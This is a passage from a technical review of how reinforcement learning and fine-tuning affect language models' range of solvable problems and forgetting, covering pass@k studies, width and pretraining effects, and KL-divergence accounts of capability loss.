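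By contrast, a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Post-training can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves when the training data contains solutions the model didn't produce itself.

### Could the base models be guessing?

When k is very large, a model may get answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random on each attempt would score about 64% at k = 1,024, the largest k that Yue and colleagues used on AIME24. Guessing would also favour the base model, because its guesses are more varied and so more likely to include the right number.

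To check for this, Yue and colleagues read all the reasoning that led to correct answers on the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model's reasoning was sound at least once on 24 of them, and the RLVR model's on 23. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The base model still overtook the RLVR model on the remaining 18. Among the hardest of those, the base model had sound reasoning on five of six problems (excluding one unclear case) and the RLVR model on four of six.

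These are small samples, and guessing may still exaggerate the gap on AIME24. But guessing can't explain the whole reversal, because the reversal also occurred in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests.

### A failure to find collapse

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared four trained models with the models they started from, at k = 1, 5 and 10, and found no consistent collapse in pass@k. It reports that pass@k fell only where pass@1 sometimes fell too.

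Their own figures don't quite fit that description. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the RL-trained model DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points at k = 1 but lost 1.7 at k = 10. On AIME24, another model, II-Thought, gained 2.5 points at k = 1 but lost 3.6 at k = 10. Each loss amounts to about one problem, so these results are also weak evidence of collapse.

The larger problem is that k = 10 is below the range in which Yue and colleagues usually saw base models overtake the trained ones. Three of the four models also started from a distilled model, which had already learned from another model's reasoning and may have lost variety in the process. The fourth used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Given these differences, both studies can be right.

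When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the same test 20 times with different random seeds, pass@1 on the small benchmarks had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. A difference of a few problems on AIME24 is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the larger Omni-MATH test is better evidence of narrowing.

### Losses before reinforcement learning begins

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model in the same way. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with solutions. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. On GSM8K, Gemma's 100 sampled solutions to each problem increasingly repeated the same answer and sequence of calculations. Reinforcement learning afterward could lower pass@k again while pass@1 rose.

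The team recovered most of the loss by averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the fine-tuned model, usually weighting the two equally. In the earlier averaging experiments, a recovered ability could have come from the older model alone. Here the average could have a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one, so averaging did more than restore the early version's abilities. Reinforcement learning that started from the average also reached higher accuracy with less data.

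The effect was milder in a larger model. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 examples of reasoning in mathematics, science and programming, pass@k did not fall, though its growth slowed early. But the larger model was also trained on much broader data, so the difference could come from its size, its data or both.

### How the loss reaches unsolved problems

If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO gives them all the same score. Each score then equals the group's average, so the rewards produce no update. At first sight, this means RLVR shouldn't be able to harm performance on problems the model has never solved.

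Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve on its training problems. As they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, they counted the problems each model had solved at least once. They then drew the same number of answers from each model as it was before reinforcement learning. The models in training had solved more problems early on, but eventually they had solved fewer than the original models.

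This strongly suggests that training on one problem affects how the model handles others, since otherwise it would treat every unsolved problem exactly as it did before training. Song and colleagues also found that the trained models gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had not yet solved. For example, if a model solves a hundred geometry problems with coordinates and training reinforces the habit, it may stop trying similar triangles on a problem that needs them, even though no update came from that problem.

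To reduce the narrowing, Song and colleagues add a bonus for rare answers. If an answer to a problem has appeared $N$ times in training, the bonus is the smaller of 1 and $1/\sqrt{N}$. With this bonus alone, the model solved more training problems but did not reliably do better on new ones, perhaps because the bonus also encouraged it to revisit answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. If the constant is 0.5, for example, an answer seen fewer than four times gets a bonus and one seen more than four times gets a penalty. Another version penalizes repeated answers within the same batch. These last two versions beat ordinary GRPO on nearly all measures up to k = 32, which suggests that developers can avoid some of the narrowing.

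### Collapse as overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame updates on problems that the model can already solve. A small increase in a problem's success rate $p$ raises its pass@k at a rate of

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

At k = 256, this rate is 256 for a problem the model never solves, about 20 for one it solves 1% of the time, and less than a trillionth for one it solves an eighth of the time. Training often uses eight attempts per problem. A problem with even one correct attempt therefore probably has little left to add to pass@256, but standard training keeps updating on it, and each update can make the model less varied elsewhere. ("Probably" is needed because a model with a 1% success rate will sometimes get one of its eight attempts right, and its pass@256 is only about 92%.)

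The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another competition set, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. As in Yue and colleagues' experiment, the later training added little single-attempt accuracy and considerably reduced the share of problems the model could solve in many attempts.

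Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Because pass@256 combines these gains and losses, it can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems, just as benchmark averages hide forgetting and backward transfer.

An experiment in which the team updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts supports this more strongly. The model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model can learn from such problems because the team gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, without comparing it to a group average. Each update therefore makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and other answers, some of them correct, more likely.

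Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much it is still expected to add to pass@k and skips problems expected to add almost nothing. They combined it with a smaller weight on correct answers. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, base → BBG | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, BBG |
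|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 → 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 → 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 → 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG mostly preserved pass@256 while keeping large gains in pass@1, which is strong evidence that a model can become more accurate without narrowing what it can solve. It raised pass@256 only on AIME 2025, by three problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models and one training set, so it is unclear whether the result holds at other sizes or with other training data.

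*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that a small sample can lead training to settle on the wrong kind of answer on borderline problems. Its practical advice is similar, which is to preserve variety on those problems and sharpen the model only on easy ones.

### When training widens the range

Some experiments found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k even at large k. The best-known is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ProRL reported that longer training broadened the range of problems solved, mostly where the base model had solved few. This seems to contradict the losses that Yue and colleagues saw in longer training, but differences in problem difficulty may explain why the results differ.

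Cheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@1024. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model very rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

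They also had a language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster. Such strategies may not be new to the model, since one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

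Two other studies found gains at moderate k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through pretraining, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts and found that models after reinforcement learning led substantially up to k = 64, but that the lead narrowed towards k = 256. It concludes that training mainly made it easier for the model to recall facts it already held.

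### Results at different sizes

Few studies compare model sizes directly, and their results conflict. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training on some problems interfered with solving others more in Qwen2.5-Math-7B than in smaller models. After GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model could score below the 1.5-billion-parameter one at large k. This is the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were less affected, but the evidence comes from a single model family.

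Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a trillion-parameter base model in *Ring-Zero*. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the model learned to solve a wider range of problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase within that range. Their 104-billion-parameter model learned less efficiently and reached a lower performance ceiling. But a larger base model should have a higher ceiling anyway, so this doesn't show that RLVR preserved more of what the larger model could already do.

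*LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models but only makes sampling more efficient in large ones. The main evidence is that RLVR's lead over supervised fine-tuning was smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The lead could also have shrunk because the larger models had less room to improve, since the 32-billion-parameter RLVR model scored 87.6% on GSM8K.

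If narrowing depends on the starting success rate, model size should have no fixed effect, because a large model may start with the same success rate on a hard benchmark as a small model does on an easy one. A fair test would compare models of different sizes on problems they solve equally often before training, and none of these studies did that.

### Rarer solutions or lost ones

No finite number of failures can show that a success rate is zero. After 256 failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). In the two-problem example, a trained model that solved the second problem once in 1,000 attempts on average would have a pass@64 of about 6% on it, but a pass@5000 of over 99%.

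The sampling settings can also make a rare solution look lost. Yue, Cheng, Chen and their colleagues all sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on an unusual first step, and the model gives that step a 4% chance and another step the remaining 96%. These settings remove the unusual step, so the model will never produce that solution, however many times it is sampled.

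The evidence therefore suggests that RLVR makes rare solutions rarer, but doesn't establish that it erases them. To show erasure, researchers would have to sample without these cut-offs, try other prompts, and run the relearning comparison described earlier. The distinction hardly matters to someone who asks a question a few times, but it matters more to a developer planning further reinforcement learning, which needs at least an occasional success.

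## Explanations from capacity and from how far training moves the model

In some of the results so far, post-training degrades larger models less. In the Qwen2.5 family, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model lost about 17% of its correct answers to instruction tuning, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost about 9%. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that might make large networks easier to change without damage, but they tested most of them on small networks that classify images.

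### Interference between old and new skills

Suppose a developer takes a model that can translate Welsh and trains it to give polite replies. Both skills depend on the same parameters $\theta$. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on polite replies fastest:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}},$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the new loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient of the loss on Welsh, that loss changes, to first order, by

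$$-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, training in politeness also improves the model's Welsh. When they point in opposite directions, its Welsh gets worse, and when they are at right angles, its Welsh doesn't change. For example, in a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$, one step raises the loss on Welsh by 0.05 if $g_{\text{new}}$ is $(-0.5, 1)$ and leaves it unchanged if $g_{\text{new}}$ is $(0, 1)$.

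A larger model might forget less because it can move in more directions, which would bring the gradients of unrelated skills closer to right angles. Random vectors get closer to right angles as the number of dimensions grows. In $d$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.08 for 100 dimensions and 0.008 for 10,000.

But if gradients were random, as this argument assumes, even a 7-billion-parameter model would forget almost nothing. The same formula gives about 0.00001 for 7 billion parameters and 0.000003 for 70 billion. Random overlaps would also help an old skill as often as they harmed it, so their effects would mostly cancel over many steps. Models of this size do forget, so the damage must come from what the skills have in common, such as whatever controls the language or length of an answer. Calculations with random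 vectors can't show whether larger models share less between skills.

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) measured forgetting in networks of different widths (numbers of units per layer). They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits in five stages, rotating the images a further 22.5 degrees at each stage. Widening the layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. In a sequence of 20 tasks with photographs, making the network eight times as wide reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so learning less does not explain why they forgot less.

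The gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in the wider networks, as the interference argument predicts. But the formula requires both gradients to be computed at nearly the same point, and Mirzadeh and colleagues computed each one at the end of training on its own task, so their measurement supports the argument only indirectly.

They also found that the number of parameters mattered less than their arrangement. The table compares networks of roughly equal size.

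| Task | Layers | Width | Parameters | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 8 | 256 units | 664,000 | 32.1 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 512 units | 670,000 | 29.6 |
| Photographs | 28 | 3 × standard | 3.58 million | 36.2 |
| Photographs | 16 | 4 × standard | 3.24 million | 37.0 |
| Photographs | 10 | 8 × standard | 3.72 million | 29.4 |

The wide, shallow networks forgot less than the deep, narrow ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute this partly to larger gradients in the early layers of deep networks, which push the parameters further from the old solution.

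They give a mathematical example in which two models have the same capacity but differ in what they forget. A one-layer linear model and a two-layer one can represent the same functions if the middle layer is wide enough. Yet for some pairs of tasks, gradient descent makes the two-layer model forget the first task and leaves the one-layer model's performance intact. Having room for both skills is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, which also depends on the path that training takes.

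### Pretraining and separate representations

The networks in those experiments started from random parameters, whereas post-training starts from a pretrained model. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) studied pretrained models, and Bai and colleagues cited this work as a likely explanation for the alignment bonus in large models.

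Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained image networks on about 14 million labelled pictures. They then trained each network to tell apart five kinds of object, including aeroplanes and cats, and then five others, including dogs and ships. A transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five kinds while learning the second five, whereas one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%.

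Larger models also had an advantage on six other image datasets, including birds, cars and house numbers. Among the transformers, the lowest average error over two successive tasks fell as a power of model size. According to the fitted curves, a model ten times as large would make between a tenth and a half as many errors, depending on the dataset. Some of that improvement comes from learning the tasks better initially, and the curves were fitted to only three transformer sizes.

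To separate forgetting from general ability, the team stopped training the pretrained networks on the first task early, so that they were no more accurate on it than networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among the networks trained from scratch, size made no clear difference to how much they forgot.

This is a serious problem for the argument from dimensions, because pretraining doesn't change the number of parameters in a network. The results also complicate Mirzadeh and colleagues' account of depth. Depth had increased forgetting in networks trained from scratch. Ramasesh and colleagues enlarged one of their two model families, the ResNets, only by adding layers, and the deeper pretrained ResNets forgot less. Pretraining may therefore matter more than whether the extra parameters make a network wider or deeper.

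Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that large pretrained networks keep their internal representations of different classes more separate. Let $f(x)$ be the list of activations in a network's second-to-last layer for a picture $x$. For pictures $a$ from class A and $b$ from class B, they measure overlap as

$$S_{AB} = \frac{\sum_{a,b}\bigl(f(a)\cdot f(b)\bigr)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,a'}\bigl(f(a)\cdot f(a')\bigr)^2\;\sum_{b,b'}\bigl(f(b)\cdot f(b')\bigr)^2}}.$$

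The overlap is 0 if every picture of an aeroplane has a representation at right angles to every picture of a dog.

The last layer of the network shows why separation would help. It computes each output as $w \cdot f(x)$, and a training step on a dog picture $b$ adds a multiple of $f(b)$ to the weights $w$. The output for an aeroplane picture $a$ then changes in proportion to $f(a)\cdot f(b)$. If the representations $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are at right angles, training on the dog can change the weights a great deal without changing the output for the aeroplane. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) demonstrated this by rotating the representations for a second task until they were at right angles to those for the first. Predictions on the first task stayed constant during training on the second, despite large changes in the final layer.

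In a ResNet with 101 layers, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 after training from scratch and 0.466 with pretraining. Among pretrained networks, larger ones had less overlap and forgot less. Ramasesh and colleagues call this a partial explanation, which seems right, since they did not change the overlap in these networks to test whether forgetting would change too. According to their summary of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, forgetting is greatest at intermediate overlap, so a drop from very high to moderate overlap may not reduce forgetting.

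Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, also found less overlap in larger networks, in this case between the units used in two phases of training. They trained small image networks first on randomly labelled pictures and then mainly on correctly labelled ones. The narrow networks relied on many of the same highly active units in both phases, and the wide ones generally on fewer. The narrow networks also never learned the correct labels as well as networks of the same size trained on correct labels from the start. So a small network may have to repurpose units that a large one can leave unchanged.

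Their experiment measures how well a network learns new material, and less overlap in learning doesn't guarantee better retention. It also shows that the benefit of size depends on the amount of data. When the team trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters and gave the larger ones more data, early training on code, mathematics or another language made every size worse at learning English later. Similarly, in Liu and Niehues' translation experiments, forgetting depended on the size of the model relative to the amount of fine-tuning data.

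There is much less evidence from language than from images. In a preliminary test with film reviews and Wikipedia text, Ramasesh and colleagues reported similar behaviour, but the improvement with size did not follow the steep curve they had found for images. Larger language models did not consistently forget less in *CapTrack*, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments they forgot more on the reported measure.

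### Spreading a change over many units

Another explanation is that each unit needs to change less in a wider network. To change the network's output, each unit in a layer of 100 has to contribute a noticeable share of the change, while each unit in a layer of 10,000 can contribute a much smaller share. The features that the units detect then stay almost the same, so old skills that rely on those features may survive.

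In the extreme case, the trained network is almost a linear function of the change in its parameters:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Theorists call this the lazy regime, because training hardly changes the features and only recombines them. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. For example, a network that already has vertical-edge detectors might learn to give them more weight in the lazy regime, but replace some of them with wheel detectors in the rich regime.

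Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that width reduces forgetting only when it makes a network lazier, meaning that its features change less during training. They trained image networks on a series of tasks and controlled the amount of feature change with a number $\gamma_0$, which ranges from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). With the usual scaling, wider networks were lazier and forgot less. With a scaling that keeps the amount of feature change constant as width grows, wider networks forgot about as much as narrower ones.

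They also derived how fast forgetting builds up when a network learns a second task. Let $\Delta_a$ be the target minus the network's output for an old example $a$, and $\Delta_b$ the same for a new example $b$. The squared error on the old task, halved, grows at a rate of

$$-\sum_{a,b}\Delta_a\,K_{ab}\,\Delta_b,$$

where $K_{ab}$ is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs for $a$ and $b$. This is the interference formula again, written in terms of outputs. In the lazy regime $K$ hardly changes, so examples that barely interfere at the start of training still barely interfere at the end. In the rich regime $K$ changes during training, and low interference at the start guarantees nothing later.

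Forgetting stayed low up to a $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1 and rose sharply above it. Greater width reduced forgetting only below that level. At every width, average accuracy over all tasks peaked near this level. Networks whose features changed less learned new tasks poorly, and those whose features changed more forgot too much.

This result explains why earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for only five passes through each task's data, and their wider networks stayed closer to their earlier parameters. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) trained on each task until the network stopped improving and found that forgetting no longer fell with width. Graldi and colleagues revisited that experiment and found that longer training with fairly large learning rates moved the networks further from the lazy regime.

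The mathematical results in favour of size fit the same pattern. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) found that forgetting fell as a linear regression model gained parameters. The features in such a model are fixed, so it always meets the condition under which Graldi and colleagues found that width helps. Even then, the benefit may level off. According to *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025), Guha and Lakshman showed in 2024 that greater width reduces forgetting, but with diminishing returns.

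Pretraining can make a network lazy without any change in scaling. When each task in Graldi and colleagues' experiments covered many image classes, the features learned in the first task were useful for later ones. Networks with enough feature learning changed their features a lot during the first task and very little afterwards, and wider networks then forgot less. The team calls this the pretraining effect, and it would explain why size helped Ramasesh and colleagues' pretrained networks but not the ones they trained from scratch.

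If the same holds for language models, size should protect against short post-training that resembles pretraining, but less so when post-training is long or very different from pretraining. Harmon and colleagues' results fit this loosely. Light reasoning training caused about half as much forgetting at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion, while instruction tuning, which is usually heavier, caused only about a fifth less in the larger model. This is only weak evidence, because the two kinds of training also differed in their data and starting models. If this explanation is right, early results from light post-training may overstate how well size protects current assistants.

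### Easier adaptation

Larger models might also need less training to learn the same behaviour. This idea usually comes from two papers published before the first RLHF assistants.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers a pretrained model needs to learn a task. They fixed a random matrix $P$ and trained only a short list of numbers $z$:

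$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest length of $z$ that is enough to reach a set share, usually 90%, of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with a few hundred million parameters, 200 numbers were enough to reach that level on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same number of pretraining updates.

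Changing a model along only a few dimensions can still do a lot of damage, so a large model that could learn to be an assistant this way wouldn't necessarily keep its other abilities intact. In Palit and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a single direction in the change to each weight matrix caused much of the loss. Ordinary training also isn't designed to find a low-dimensional solution, even if one exists.

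*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) as finding that the benefit of pretraining for a new task consistently grows with the number of parameters. A larger model should then need fewer new examples to reach a given level of performance, and so fewer training steps that could interfere with old skills.

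This advantage disappears unless developers use it to shorten training. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model learns a polite style from 5,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model needs 20,000. If the developer trains both on the same million examples, both get far more training than they needed. Canale stopped training each model once it reached its target, and larger models needed fewer examples to correct risky answers. But Canale didn't measure lost ability, so we can't tell whether needing fewer examples protected the larger models.

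### How far the answers move

Parameters may be the wrong place to look for the size of a change, because some parameters can move a long way without affecting what a model writes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends mainly on how far the model's answers to the new task move. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards, their measure is

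$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\bigr].$$

This swaps the two models in the RLHF penalty, so it is largest when the trained model almost never gives answers that were common before training. It requires no data about the old skills, which helps because nobody can list everything a language model knows.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and others used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. As the GRPO models got better at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models improved on the new task only by losing a substantial part of their benchmark performance, most of all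 after training on mathematics.

To find out what predicted these losses, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct responses to a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained.

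| Quantity | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL, as defined above | 0.96 |
| KL with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Change in parameters, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

Another experiment with the digits makes it unlikely that KL is just a by-product of the training method. For each picture, the team calculated the distribution over correct answers that was closest to the network's existing outputs, and used it to generate labels for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT can preserve old skills if its target answers are close enough to the model's own. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found consistent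 results in language models, where SFT caused less forgetting when the training examples came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started because it trains on answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, it ends at the correct policy closest to the starting model. In the earlier example, the starting model suggests Milo 50% of the time, Luna 40% and Biscuit 10%, and the checker rejects only Biscuit. The closest correct policy suggests Milo 56% of the time and Luna 44%, and its KL divergence from the starting model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is 0.11.

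Real training steps don't quite meet those conditions. The earlier calculation with exact gradients ended at about 73% Milo and 27% Luna, a divergence of about 0.17. That is still much smaller than the 0.92 that would result from SFT on examples from a teacher that always says Luna.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it penalizes wrong answers, as Lai and colleagues had proposed. A version that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that penalized wrong answers but used only examples from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the penalties.

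The relation between KL and forgetting is weaker in *Retaining by Doing*. Across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, or about 27% of the variation, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. The estimates used 100 examples each, so noise may explain part of the difference. Pooling different models could also weaken the relation, if the same KL causes more forgetting in one model than in another.

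InstructGPT is harder to explain by how far training moves the model, because its reading comprehension scores did not recover even under a much stronger KL penalty. A small average divergence evidently doesn't guarantee that the model keeps every skill.

### Whether larger models have less far to move

Shenfeld and colleagues' theory makes a prediction about size, although they don't present it as one. If a model already answers correctly with probability $p$, the closest policy that is always correct has a divergence of

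$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

This divergence is 0.7 for a large model that succeeds half the time and 3.0 for a small model that succeeds 5% of the time. The large model should therefore have to move much less to master the same task, and it should forget less if the same divergence does equal damage at both sizes.

Shenfeld and colleagues did test three model sizes, but only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Qwen2.5 assistants with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the science questions. The larger models started with better scores on the old benchmarks, but the trade-off was the same at every size, and high accuracy on the science questions always came with substantial losses elsewhere. This is some of the most direct evidence against a protective effect of size, because the team compared ranges of settings rather than single runs. However, it covers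 only one task and one model family, and the prediction above is about reinforcement learning. How far SFT moves a model also depends on how much the teacher's answers differ from the model's own, and a better model may still write very differently from its teacher.

Another possible reason size didn't help is that SFT changes the model's features too much for the lazy regime to apply. Shenfeld and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs to measure how similar a model's internal representations were before and after training, with 1 meaning no change. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after SFT with the same final accuracy. If features change that much in SFT, Graldi and colleagues' results suggest that extra width would do little to prevent forgetting. By the same reasoning, size could still help in reinforcement learning, where the features stayed nearly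 fixed.

A direct test would use reinforcement learning to bring models of several sizes to the same reward and record how far each had moved. Shenfeld and colleagues compared model sizes by accuracy, so their comparison does not show whether larger models move less. The confidence figures from Hu and colleagues' study suggest that they don't, because post-training changed the answer probabilities of the larger Qwen2.5 models more. However, those models were not trained to equal reward, and their training was not aimed at multiple-choice exams.

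Even a finding that larger models move less would not show that they degrade less. Shenfeld and colleagues established the link between KL divergence and forgetting in a tiny image network and a 3-billion-parameter language model, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how it behaves in the largest models. The same divergence might do less damage in a large model, because its representations are more separate, or more damage, because it has more capabilities to lose.

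### Length of pretraining

Comparisons between model sizes are usually confounded by the amount of pretraining text per parameter. Developers often pretrain the small and large models in a family on similar amounts of text, so the small ones get far more per parameter. For example, 10 trillion tokens is about 3,300 tokens per parameter for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 310 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

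In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after instruction tuning. They instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute the drop to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that the same change to its parameters does more harm.

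Small models may therefore look fragile partly because developers pretrain them on so many tokens relative to their size. This could account for some of the difference between the 3- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. If fragility depends on the number of tokens per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 74 trillion tokens to match the ratio of OLMo-1B at 2.3 trillion. But the ratio may not be the right measure, and a large model could become fragile before or after that point.

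Ramasesh and colleagues found the opposite effect in images. They tested one transformer after 50,000 to 250,000 steps of pretraining. It forgot less the longer it had trained, and they never saw more pretraining make forgetting worse. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* cites a possible explanation from Mehta and colleagues, that pretraining brings a network to a flatter region of the loss, where a change of a given size does less harm. The two opposite findings could both be true if pretraining first makes a model more robust and then, after a very large amount of text, more fragile.

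To separate the effect of size from that of pretraining length, researchers could give the same post-training to versions of several models saved at different points in pretraining. They could compare models of different sizes at equal tokens per parameter, and models of one size at different ratios. If small models forgot no more than large ones at equal ratios, the apparent benefit of size in the Qwen2.5 family would come largely from how long each model had trained relative to its size. A developer could then make a small model more robust by stopping its pretraining earlier, though it would know less.

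## Explanations from feedback data, reward models and test format

Bai and colleagues trained all seven of their models on the same feedback and gave them the same tests, and both may have suited the large models better. In that case, size itself might not protect a model from losing accuracy. Changing the feedback or the test should then remove the small models' loss without adding parameters, whereas a loss caused by lack of capacity should persist whatever feedback or test the researchers choose.

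### Feedback on a larger model's answers

A 52-billion-parameter model wrote both replies in nearly every comparison in the Anthropic feedback, so the reward model learned to rank a large model's replies. A 13-million-parameter model writes very different ones. If asked how to descale a kettle, it might give one reply that mentions vinegar in a broken sentence and another that is fluent but about teapots. Hardly any pair in the feedback looks like this, so the reward model could easily score the reply about teapots higher.

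Bai and colleagues say this mismatch probably caused the unstable training in their smaller models, and they mention it in a footnote as a possible reason for the size trend in their benchmark scores. They saw a similar oddity in reward models trained on a public set of summaries written by a 6-billion-parameter model. The reward models' accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and they suggest that the size of the model that wrote the summaries may be responsible.

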